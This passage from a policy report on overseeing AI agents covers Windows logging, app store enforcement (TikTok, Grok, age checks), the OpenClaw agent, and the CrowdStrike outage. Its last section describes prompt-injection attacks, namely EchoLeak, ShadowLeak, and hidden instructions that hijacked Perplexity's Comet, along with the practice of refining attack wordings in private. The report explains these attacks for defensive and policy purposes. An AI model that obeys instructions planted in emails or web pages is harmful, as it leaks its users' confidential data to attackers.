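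An agent log can record much less than Recall because it covers only what the agent does, and the separate desktop keeps most of the user's own activity out of the agent's view. Storing every request and the contents of every file would recreate much of Recall's problem. File names, tools and times are enough to answer most questions about the bookkeeper's tax return, and the malicious invoice is still in her Downloads folder if someone needs to examine it. A company may have good reason to log more about an agent that can move its money, but that is a weak argument for logging as much about an assistant on a home computer.

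Microsoft has its own commercial interest in these records. It runs Agent 365, which now connects to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it sells Copilot in competition with them. Customers and competitors therefore need enforceable limits on how Microsoft uses records of what customers ask those agents to do.

A regulator has no standing access to any of this and would have to demand records from the user, her employer or Microsoft in a particular case. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems and lets authorities ask for them, but the EU has postponed those duties, and an agent that totals invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

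Where Windows attaches an agent's name to each action, Microsoft could tell regulators how often it blocked each agent and how many attacks it confirmed, without regulators reading anyone's files. Apple would find it harder to produce comparable figures for Siri's failures because its servers keep no requests. For home PCs, Microsoft would first have to collect the counts, preferably with the owner's consent. An outside auditor would also need to check that Microsoft counted Copilot's failures as strictly as Claude's.

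## App stores as enforcers

Windows can restrict an agent while it works, but an app store can act earlier by preventing people from installing the agent's app. Apple and Google run the main phone app stores outside China, so if both rejected an assistant's app, it would be kept off most of the world's smartphones. They have enforced their own rules on software since 2008, and governments increasingly want them to enforce public rules too.

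### How a store controls an app

A company that wants to publish an iPhone app must join Apple's developer programme under its legal name. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that in 2025 Apple turned down more than 138,000 developer enrolments and terminated 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. Google also checks the identity of developers in its store, Google Play. In August 2025 it announced plans to extend these checks to people who distribute Android apps elsewhere, starting with four countries in September 2026.

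The developer then submits the app for review. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require a working login and live servers so that the reviewer can try every feature. Apple's reviewers, with help from machine learning, examined 9.1 million new apps and updates in 2025 and rejected over 2 million of them. Many developers fix the problem and resubmit, so the number of apps that Apple kept out for good is smaller. Some of the rules are precise, such as the one on who may publish a drug dosage calculator, while others rely on Apple's judgment. For example, the guidelines forbid content that is "just plain creepy", and describe the limit by quoting a Supreme Court justice's "I'll know it when I see it".

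App store review will soon cover some of what agents do. Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers* describes a preview released this autumn that lets any app offer Siri custom actions, such as booking a table or placing an order. Apple will accept apps with these actions in its store from spring 2027. A reviewer could then reject an action that spends money without asking the user first.

When a store removes an app, people can no longer download or update it, but copies already on phones usually keep working. To disable those copies, the store's owner has to use the operating system. Google can do this on Android through Play Protect. Apple can revoke the certificate that an iPhone checks before it runs certain software, as it did to Facebook in January 2019. Facebook had used a certificate meant for staff apps to distribute a research app that monitored the phones of people, including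 teenagers. The revocation also disabled Facebook's internal staff apps.

### What the stores require of AI apps

Apple changed its privacy rules in November 2025 (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*). An app must now disclose where it sends personal data. It must also get explicit permission before it shares any with another company's AI (Digital Watch, *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*). Reviewers check that the app explains what data it sends, names the recipient and asks permission first, according to a rejection notice quoted on Apple's developer forum (*iOS App Review*). The developer who posted the notice said Apple kept rejecting the app for the same reason despite changes. Google has told developers that its rules on disclosure, consent and limited use also apply to AI from other companies.

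These rules help people who use a model through someone else's product and may not know which company runs the model. But a user who allows a scheduling app to send her calendar to OpenAI has learned nothing about what the app may do to the calendar afterwards. A reviewer can confirm that the permission box appears but can't easily check what the app's servers pass on later.

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers chatbots and apps that generate images or video. Developers must prevent prohibited output, such as material that exploits children, and must let users report offensive results from inside the app. Apple mostly applied its general content rules to AI until mid-October 2026. *Apple updates App Store rules* (Moon, 2026) reports that Apple then tightened those rules against nonconsensual intimate images. Apps that host users' content must now proactively prevent and remove such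 images, including AI-generated ones.

Apple and Google seem to have written most of these rules for apps that produce text and pictures. The security standards that Google may set for assistants on Android are closer to what agents need, but an assistant can be listed in the store without meeting them.

### TikTok and the $5,000 penalty

In April 2024 Congress passed a law to make ByteDance sell TikTok's American business, because it feared that China's government could use the app for spying or propaganda. Without a sale, app stores could not distribute or update TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025, and hosting companies could not serve it. A store that disobeyed risked a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American who kept using the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the penalty could in theory reach $850 billion, more than twice Apple's annual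 revenue.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January. The next night Apple and Google removed TikTok and other ByteDance apps from their stores, and TikTok shut down its American service. The service returned within a day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. TikTok's hosting companies relied on that promise. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores even after Trump signed an order on 20 January telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. For almost four weeks, Americans who already had TikTok could still use it, but nobody could download or update it through the stores. TikTok returned to both stores on 13 February, after the attorney general assured the companies in writing that they would face no penalties.

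Congress had not changed the law. Trump kept extending the pause until a joint venture with mostly American investors took over TikTok's US business in January 2026. So the stores will act within hours on a clear order backed by a ruinous fine, but a president who dislikes the order can undo it with a letter. A regulator that relied on the stores to keep a dangerous AI app from the public would face the same risk.

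Removal also had little effect on people who already had the app. They lost access on 18 January because TikTok shut down its own service. Once the service returned, the app's absence from the stores mainly meant that they missed updates, including any security fixes. Similarly, in February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended downloads of its AI chatbot in South Korea at the request of the country's privacy regulator, but people could still use the copies on their phones or open DeepSeek's website.

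### Grok and the "nudify" apps

Apple and Google had to decide for themselves whether to allow Grok in their app stores, because no law specifically mentioned it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available in its own app and on the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

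In January three Democratic senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem. They wrote in a letter, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, that there could be "no mistake about X's knowledge". According to AppleInsider, they also reminded the companies of their quick action against ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. Apple had removed it in October 2025, on the day the attorney general demanded it.

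Neither store removed X or Grok, and Apple said almost nothing in public. In April, MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok, citing a letter to the senators that NBC News had obtained. According to 9to5Mac's fuller account of the letter, Apple found both apps in breach of its guidelines and told their developers to produce a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first Grok update because the changes did not go far enough, then accepted only one of the two revised apps. Grok passed only after Apple warned that more changes were needed, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

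Apple's main leverage over Grok was the threat of removing it from the App Store. Rejecting an update is a weak penalty for a service like Grok, because the previous version normally stays in the store. Grok also generates its images on xAI's servers, so xAI could tighten or loosen its restrictions without sending Apple anything to review.

Other authorities pressed X in the same weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and by the 15th X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* adds that X announced a block on such images in countries where they are illegal and restricted the account's image tools to paying subscribers. Because all this happened within about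 two weeks, it is hard to say how much of the change Apple caused.

Regulators have been open about their investigations of Grok but slow to finish them, whereas Apple could have removed the app in an afternoon. Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, was still issuing updates on its investigation in mid-October. In December, Vergnolle still treated the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce its law on online platforms.

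Apple had some reasons to hesitate over removing X that it would not have with a small developer's app. Removal would have taken a source of news and conversation from millions of people who had done nothing wrong. xAI was also suing Apple, claiming that the App Store favoured ChatGPT, and would surely have used a removal as evidence.

Yet small developers were also escaping enforcement. In January the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 "nudify" apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, as reported in Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). Apple removed 28 after the group and CNBC contacted it. In April the group could still find such apps by searching for words like "undress", and both stores ran ads for similar ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies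 Against Them* (2026). Fear of Musk cannot explain why the stores carried these apps. Apple and Google either were not looking very hard or had little incentive to, since they earn money from the ads and usually take a share of in-app payments.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, made that accusation in July, when he demanded the removal of 13 more apps. TechSpot reports that he wrote to the two companies, accusing them of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images by hosting the apps and taking a cut. Most of the apps were advertised as face-swapping tools, which are harder to recognise from a description.

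The stores' procedures have improved since. Apple said in June that it could remove apps with no plan for fixing content violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). It had privately made a similar demand of X and Grok. In August, Google's head of trust and safety for Android wrote in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026) that Google now tests AI apps repeatedly after approval. Google expects reviewers to have access to paid features, may ask for proof that the underlying model refuses explicit edits, and cuts offenders off from advertising income. Much of the pressure for these changes came from outsiders who searched the stores and published what they found, which is the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described.

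### Age checks at the store

Several American states want the stores to control who can download an app as well as which apps are available. Texas's App Store Accountability Act requires a store to verify every user's age by "commercially reasonable methods", according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. The store must link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's permission for downloads and purchases. Developers must give their apps age ratings.

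Suppose a 15-year-old in Houston wants an app that offers an AI companion. Her mother gets a request on her own phone and can check the app's age rating before she answers. Apple gives an 18+ rating to any app with a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content, but it relies on the developer to declare that content. If the mother approves the app, she can withdraw her approval later, and the developer must ask again after a "significant change" to the app. Apple lets the developer decide which changes are significant. A developer who replaced a cautious model with a flirtatious one might decide that the change was not significant, and the mother would not be told about it.

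| State | How the age check works | Parental consent | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | The store verifies each user's age | Required for a minor's downloads and purchases | Passed in March 2025, with the main duties then due from May 2026 |
| Texas | The store verifies each user's age | Required for a minor's downloads and purchases | Enforceable since June 2026, during a court challenge |
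| California | Whoever sets up the device enters the user's age, without proof | Not required by this law | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

The Texas law was due to take effect in January 2026, but federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it on 23 December 2025. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a child could enter. He also objected to the speech the law compels from stores and developers (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2025). On 4 June the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, let the law take effect, describing its purpose as helping parents supervise downloads. Apple began applying it to new accounts in Texas the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026), other companies had put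 their preparations aside and had to start again.

In early July the Supreme Court refused to restore the block, in an unsigned order without reasons. None of these orders settled whether the law is constitutional. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026), Texas says it is regulating commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection. The challengers say that children have substantial free speech rights, and the law exempts very little beyond emergency services and the organisations that run college entrance exams. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group that brought one of the lawsuits, expected an expedited hearing in August.

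Checking ages at the app store is more practical for families, who would prove their ages once, to a company that already has their payment details, rather than having to send identity documents to what might be fifty apps. Meta has lobbied for laws of this kind, which would move much of the work and blame from its own apps to Apple and Google. But the Texas law also requires adults to prove their age, even to download a weather app. California's approach collects much less information, but a child who sets up her own phone can lie about her age.

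All of these schemes leave a large gap because most chatbots also have websites. The girl in Houston can open those sites in her phone's browser, where the app store doesn't ask for her mother's approval.

### How far a store's power reaches

The case for using app stores as enforcers is mainly that they can act against developers more easily than governments can. A "nudify" app may come from a developer abroad whom San Francisco would struggle to find or sue. Apple and Google already have that developer's registration and payment records, employ people to test the app, and can remove it from search results on every phone at once. Kraakman's conditions are met fairly well here, since the harm is serious, penalties on the developer often fail, and the stores' own incentives have been too weak. A small developer without a well-known website also loses most of its customers if the store removes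 its app.

That last point does not hold for the biggest AI companies. Apple tells rejected developers in its guidelines that "there is always the open Internet". ChatGPT began as a website, and many people know Grok and Claude well enough to find them without a store. Removing the phone app for an agent like one of OpenAI's Dots would take away one way of giving it instructions but leave the agent running. Stores also have less control over software on computers, because most people install it without using Apple's or Microsoft's store, and some agents run entirely outside these platforms.

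Apple must allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU and Japan, and has agreed to allow them in Brazil. It still checks apps before they appear in those stores, but against fewer rules. Its ban on pornography, for example, applies only in its own store. Since October it has said explicitly that it will block apps that facilitate child exploitation from other stores too.

Reviewers also see very little of an AI service. A review is soon out of date if the developer changes the model, as with Google's certificates for assistants. This problem is older than AI. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a calculator, and then changed to defraud people. Those developers meant to deceive Apple, but an honest developer can introduce a fault into an AI app just by switching to a newer model, and both the developer and Apple may miss it. Google's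 repeated testing is a sensible response, and the stores could go further by requiring developers to report model changes, which could trigger a new test. Testing would still not show the stores what an agent did for a particular user, which is probably for the best given how much private material agents handle.

Critics complain both that the app stores remove too much and that they remove too little. Both complaints can be true, because Apple and Google respond to whoever can hurt them. Apple removed ICEBlock within hours of the attorney general's demand but negotiated with xAI in private. In 2021 both companies removed an app that helped Russians vote tactically against the ruling party, after the authorities threatened to prosecute their local staff. In August 2023 Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before China began requiring such services to get approval.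 A government that wants to control what chatbots say about it can use the stores as easily as one that wants to protect children.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the stores' decisions. Apple publishes yearly totals, including the number of apps it removes at governments' request, but nobody could have learned from them that Grok was breaking Apple's rules. In the EU, both stores are very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, so they must give developers reasons for a removal, assess the risks their services create and submit to outside audits. The United States has no general equivalent. A modest step would be to require stores to publish, within a few days, any government demand to remove an app and any finding that a widely used app has broken their safety rules. Americans would then have learned in January, not April, that Apple considered Grok unsafe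 enough to threaten to remove it, and they could have read the attorney general's demand when ICEBlock was removed.

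## OpenClaw: agents that run outside the platforms

App stores cannot screen a program that people download from its developers and run on their own machines. OpenClaw is the best-known agent of this kind, so it is a good test of how much agent activity platform rules would miss. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, and it spread worldwide in early 2026. He joined OpenAI that February. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now runs the project on donations. OpenAI is one of the donors but has no control over the project, according to OpenClaw.

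### A program on the user's own machine

The announcement of OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, describes a user whose brother messages her to ask which iPad she bought for their father. She tells the agent to find the answer and send it to him, instead of searching her email for the receipt herself.

Her instruction goes to the Gateway, a program that runs all the time on her computer. She can write to it from a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, even when she is out. The Gateway sends the instruction to an AI model, along with any of its notes that seem relevant. The model replies with an action, such as a search of her mailbox. The Gateway carries it out using her login and sends the result back to the model. After a few rounds, the brother has his answer.

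Her login details, past sessions and the agent's memory stay on her computer, according to OpenClaw's documentation. The memory is a set of text files that she can open and edit. The model usually runs on another company's servers, and she can switch from Claude to GPT or DeepSeek with one command without losing the memory or the connections. She can also install add-ons called skills. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that agents of this kind can extend themselves by changing their own code. Unless she turns on a sandbox, the agent can open files outside its own folder.

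The big platforms still play a small part. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) mentions companion apps for iPhones and Android phones, and OpenClaw has a Chrome extension that gives the agent access only to the tabs its user shares. But both are optional. Windows can confine agents built to use its containers, but people also run the Gateway on Linux machines and rented servers.

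### How many people use it, and for what

Nobody has a reliable count of OpenClaw's users. Each installation checks for updates once a day by default, but the check carries no identifier for the user or the machine, and OpenClaw warns that its optional statistics do not measure active users. Outsiders can't count its actions either, because it works under the user's identity and leaves no public trace that Amplifying, a site that ranks AI agents, can attribute to it.

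The indirect measures vary widely. A machine-written summary of a talk by Steinberger, Summify's *What Happens When 4.7 Million People Let It Cook*, puts weekly downloads at between 835,000 and 4.7 million, but one person may download the program many times. Some researchers scan the internet for installations that outsiders can reach. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, while the scanning company Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March, according to longform.social. These scans also miss installations that their owners have set up properly. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, slightly under a fifth had used OpenClaw. These figures are all consistent with a total of between a few hundred thousand and a few million users.

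Even if each of the 4.7 million downloads in OpenClaw's busiest week came from a different person, those people would equal only about 0.4% of ChatGPT's weekly users. But most people use ChatGPT for conversation, while OpenClaw can work through the night on a schedule. In early December it ranked ninth among the apps on OpenRouter, which passes requests from apps to hundreds of models, with 10.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text (OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*). OpenClaw therefore probably accounts for a much larger share of agent activity than of users, though no one has published a total for agent activity.

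OpenClaw lists daily briefings, research, reminders, form-filling and tasks sent from a phone as the main everyday uses. The best evidence on how well these go comes from *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, in which Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from February to April 2026 and used AI models to pick out 73,093 first-person accounts. The models labelled what mattered to each writer and whether the writer got it. Writers got what they wanted in 67.7% of the accounts about how effectively the agent did its tasks, but in only 34.7% of those about the money and effort it took. Those who described supervising the agent were mostly dissatisfied. Reddit attracts enthusiasts and people with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for other users. The difficulty of supervision is still worrying, because the user is often the only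 supervisor.

### The case for separable agents

FitzGerald (2026) argues in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (Tech Policy Press) that people should not have to get the agent and the model from the same company. An agent learns its user's habits over time, so switching to another company's agent means teaching the new one everything again. The company that runs the agent also builds a detailed profile of the user and can steer her towards its own products with a single recommendation. OpenClaw avoids much of this by keeping the memory on the user's machine and letting her change the model. FitzGerald concludes that lock-in is a choice made by the leading companies, and wants users to have at least the right to export their data and memories in a standard format.

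OpenClaw's users do take advantage of the choice, and have used 504 different models on OpenRouter. But FitzGerald accepts that an agent also needs access to the services where people keep their messages and files. He thinks projects like OpenClaw cannot offer a real alternative unless regulators make the big platforms provide that access.

In China, the platforms offered OpenClaw themselves, on their own terms. Caixin Global (2026) reports that ByteDance put OpenClaw features into its office app, Feishu, and Tencent did the same in QQ and WeChat Work. Tencent also introduced QClaw, which lets people control OpenClaw from inside WeChat. About three months earlier, WeChat had been logging out people who used ByteDance's phone agent. The established firms absorbed an outside agent within weeks because they already had the users, much as Teece would predict. Separating the agent from the model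 therefore does not guarantee that people will get the agent from an independent provider.

### Security problems and official responses

An agent that holds passwords and reads email from strangers is an obvious target. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories (formal reports of weaknesses) between 31 January and 15 April. According to *ASTELD*, attackers could have directly taken over at least 15,000 of the exposed installations in late March. Criminals have also published malicious skills, including two that steal information from Macs (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*).

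Steinberger has complained that AI wrote many of the security reports and that their senders had not fully tested them, so the figure of 470 may overstate the problem. The security firm Trail of Bits later audited the program and confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical, and the project fixed all those it could act on (ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026)). But version 2.0 still did not turn on the sandbox by default, and an audit cannot stop users from giving the agent too much access.

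Researchers can at least examine OpenClaw. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compared a commercial assistant with OpenClaw because the assistant's closest commercial competitors offered no way to run the same tests. Outsiders therefore know more about OpenClaw's code than about the code of most built-in assistants, though they know less about how people use it.

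Companies warned people about OpenClaw and also built safer versions of it. Satya Nadella compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it. Nvidia released NemoClaw, which adds security and privacy tools.

OpenClaw became a public craze in China, where people queued to have it installed on their laptops (Gordon, 2026, *‘Raise a lobster’*). MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) reports that in March the national computer emergency team warned that poor settings could expose users to attack. The government also restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that staff at state-run banks had to remove it even from their personal devices. Meanwhile, several local governments announced support for businesses built on it. The restrictions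 worked through employers, which can give their staff orders without controlling the software.

### Which oversight points remain

The EU's AI Act largely exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. The EU's new product liability rules also exclude open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If OpenClaw sends a tax return to the wrong address, its user may have no company to hold responsible, even though several companies could have noticed or stopped the error.

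| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | If the model runs on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests, and any messages or files sent with them | A request, or a customer's access | No longer involved |
| Cloud host | Network traffic and use of the server | The server | Involved only if the Gateway is on a rented server |
| Mail, calendar or shop | Actions in its own service | One action, or the account | Unchanged |
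| Payment firm | Payee, amount and time | One payment, or the card | Unchanged |

A developer that serves its own model sees the most and can act quickly. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people use OpenClaw through their Claude subscriptions and made them pay for each use instead, according to the anonymous *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*. The reason seems to have been cost, not safety, and the restriction may not have lasted, since by August OpenClaw's set-up could use Claude subscriptions. Still, Anthropic was able to impose it without anyone's help. But users can divide their work among several models, as FitzGerald recommends for privacy, and then no single developer sees everything an agent is doing.

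Cloud hosts could prevent many accidents, because a host that installs OpenClaw for thousands of customers can close it to the public internet for all of them. *ASTELD* lists cloud deployment among the common reasons for exposure, and China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) found that five major cloud providers offered one-click installation within weeks of the craze starting.

The agent still deals with mail companies, shops and banks, though they may not recognise it when it uses its owner's login. Payment firms have less need to recognise it, because EU law makes them ask the customer to confirm many online purchases. This protects the customer only if the agent cannot confirm the purchase itself. Payment firms also have great power and are subject to little public control. In 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, although no court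 had ordered them to.

The user's own machine has the fullest record because it stores the session history. After a fraud, an investigator with the user's permission could learn much more from it than from Apple's Siri servers, which keep nothing. But nobody monitors that record while the agent works, and the user can delete it.

### What open-weight models change

Developers have less power to oversee open-weight models, because these can run without the developer's servers. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. If a closed model's developer refuses to help with a dangerous task, this may therefore delay a determined person by only a few months, until an open-weight model can help with it.

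Many OpenClaw users already prefer cheaper models from companies known for open weights. Nine of OpenClaw's ten most-used models on OpenRouter in early December came from the Chinese companies StepFun, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and from Nvidia. The only OpenAI model was tenth, with about 4% of the top model's traffic. These figures leave out users who connect directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably understate the popularity of closed models.

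Every request in those figures also went through a company's servers. Open weights let many firms run the same model, so a regulator has more companies to deal with, some of them abroad. Only someone who runs the model on her own hardware avoids these companies, and the strongest open-weight models are generally too large for an ordinary laptop. A home user normally has to accept a weaker model or rent a server, which again involves a company. Smaller models will improve, though, so this limit will probably weaken.

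### Would strict platform rules push people outside?

Platform rules would probably cover most ordinary users once they have agents, because most people will use whatever comes with their phone. The rules would miss the most determined users. Tighter rules for Siri or Gemini would hardly affect a serious criminal, who can write his own agent or change OpenClaw's code. But few of OpenClaw's users are trying to escape supervision. Most seem to want help with their inbox, and protecting them from attackers matters more than preventing them from doing harm.

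Strict rules might still drive some ordinary users away. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a guide for company security chiefs, warns that staff may adopt OpenClaw whether or not their employer approves. A ban at work could then leave the employer knowing less about what its staff use. Price also leads users to switch, and many had moved to cheaper models before Anthropic's change. China Innovation Watch reports that Chinese models already had 61% of OpenRouter's traffic in late February, over a month earlier.

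Most people have stayed on the platforms so far because OpenClaw is difficult to use. In Ma and colleagues' study, writers concerned with fair access to the agent got what they wanted in only 42.8% of posts, the lowest rate among six groups of values. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Version 2.0 and China's one-click installations have made the agent much easier to start using, but not much easier to use safely.

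Many people are unlikely to leave Siri for OpenClaw because they have to confirm a payment, but they might leave over a missing feature, particularly if it stays missing for as long as Siri AI has on European iPhones. Regulators can give people less reason to leave by putting some duties on banks and mail companies instead of on the platforms. If a bank has to confirm every large payment that an agent makes, its customers can't avoid that check by switching to an agent outside the platforms.

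## Shared failures: the CrowdStrike outage and flaws in built-in assistants

A bank can check payments from any agent, but most people will still get their agent from one of a few companies, and a single fault at one of them can affect all its users at once. The largest failure of this kind so far came from ordinary security software. On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, which monitors company computers for attacks, crashed millions of Windows machines around the world.

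### One faulty file

Falcon runs partly in the Windows kernel, where it can stop a malicious program before the program does anything. CrowdStrike updates Falcon several times a day with small files that describe new methods of attack. Each release of Falcon goes through Microsoft's certification tests. The small files go out between releases because they contain data and no program code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files could crash a whole computer. A part of Falcon introduced that February expected 21 values from the rest of the program, which supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value in the 21st place, so the mismatch did no harm until the new file checked that value. Falcon tried to read it from beyond the end of the list, and because the error happened in the kernel, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed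 the mismatch because they also accepted any value in the 21st place, and its automatic checker was written as if Falcon supplied all 21. The company then sent the file to all its customers at once without first trying it on a small group.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the file hit about 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of them belonged to companies that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike had only about 15% of the security software market. The outage still affected every airline in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and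 about three-quarters of the top healthcare organisations and banks.

Delta alone cancelled more than 5,500 flights, and some bank customers could not get into their accounts (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024, *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*). Parametrix (2024), which sells insurance against such outages, estimated the direct loss to the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover no more than a fifth of that.

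Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospital networks over the internet for signs of the outage. They detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including health records, medical scans and fetal monitoring. The network scans could not show whether staff had found workarounds, so these figures measure service failures rather than harm to patients.

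Repairs took much longer than 78 minutes, because a computer that crashes while starting can't easily download a fix. Some machines recovered after several restarts, but others needed manual repair. Most of the hospital services were back within six hours, while 8% were down for more than two days. About 99% of Falcon installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

Microsoft responded that November with the Windows Resiliency Initiative. Security companies that work closely with Microsoft must now release updates gradually. Microsoft has also added a feature that searches online for a fix when a PC cannot start. Miller (2025) points out in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages* that this works only once Microsoft has published a fix, and that it does not return a PC to its earlier state.

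The most ambitious change is to move security software out of the kernel, so that a fault would usually crash only the security program. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected companies an early version of the tools for this in July 2025. Channel Dive describes the project as in its early stages and possibly years from reaching customers. A security program outside the kernel may detect a malicious process only after the process has started, and it is easier for malware to attack.

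Microsoft's controls on agents depend on the kernel for the same reasons. Anyone who builds a checkpoint that every agent must pass also has to decide what agents do when it breaks. If they stop, one bad update could halt work in every hospital that relies on them, but if they carry on unchecked, attackers have a reason to break the checkpoint. The right choice probably depends on the task. An agent that pays invoices can wait an hour, while one that sends test results to a ward perhaps should not.

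### Flaws in built-in assistants

Most of the documented flaws in built-in assistants have exposed data to theft. The best known is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant that can search an employee's email and files. An attacker would send the employee an email containing hidden instructions, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about work, it could retrieve the email along with the employee's own files, follow the instructions and leak confidential material to the attacker.

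*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes several Microsoft defences, all of which the researchers who found the flaw got past. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so the flaw could have affected many of them. Aim reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, with no action needed from customers. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

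EchoLeak was not the first such flaw in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 in which a phishing email could make Copilot gather sensitive information from the inbox, though the victim then had to click on a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim had a working version of EchoLeak, the more dangerous attack. Each repair blocked one method of attack, but Copilot still processed strangers' emails together with its user's instructions.

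ChatGPT's Deep Research, which can search a user's Gmail and the web, had a similar flaw called ShadowLeak. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring might not have recorded it.

AI browsers can be attacked through the pages they visit. In July 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that Perplexity's Comet could follow instructions hidden in a page it was summarising. In Brave's demonstration, a Reddit comment let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity issued a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete and was still finding gaps after publicly disclosing the flaw on 20 August.

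Anthropic published test results for its own browser agent that August. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its protections and 11.2% of the time with them. By November, a newer model and better safeguards had cut the rate to about 1%, though in a different set of tests. That percentage can understate the risk because everyone who uses the agent has the same model, so an attack that works on one user is likely to work on many others. A criminal can try a hundred wordings privately and send out only the one that works. That December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved.

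Several more cases became public in early 2026. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that a malicious browser extension could take over the Gemini panel in Chrome and reach the user's camera, microphone and files. Another firm, Varonis, showed that one click on a link could let an attacker extract personal data from the consumer version of Copilot. In a third case, which involved no attacker, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails marked confidential for a few weeks, although employers had set rules to prevent this. Microsoft said nobody had seen information they weren't already entitled to see.

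| Flaw | Who was exposed | Harm | From report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot | Shown by researchers; no known victims | January to May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | People who had connected Gmail to Deep Research | Shown by researchers; no known victims | June to August 2025 |
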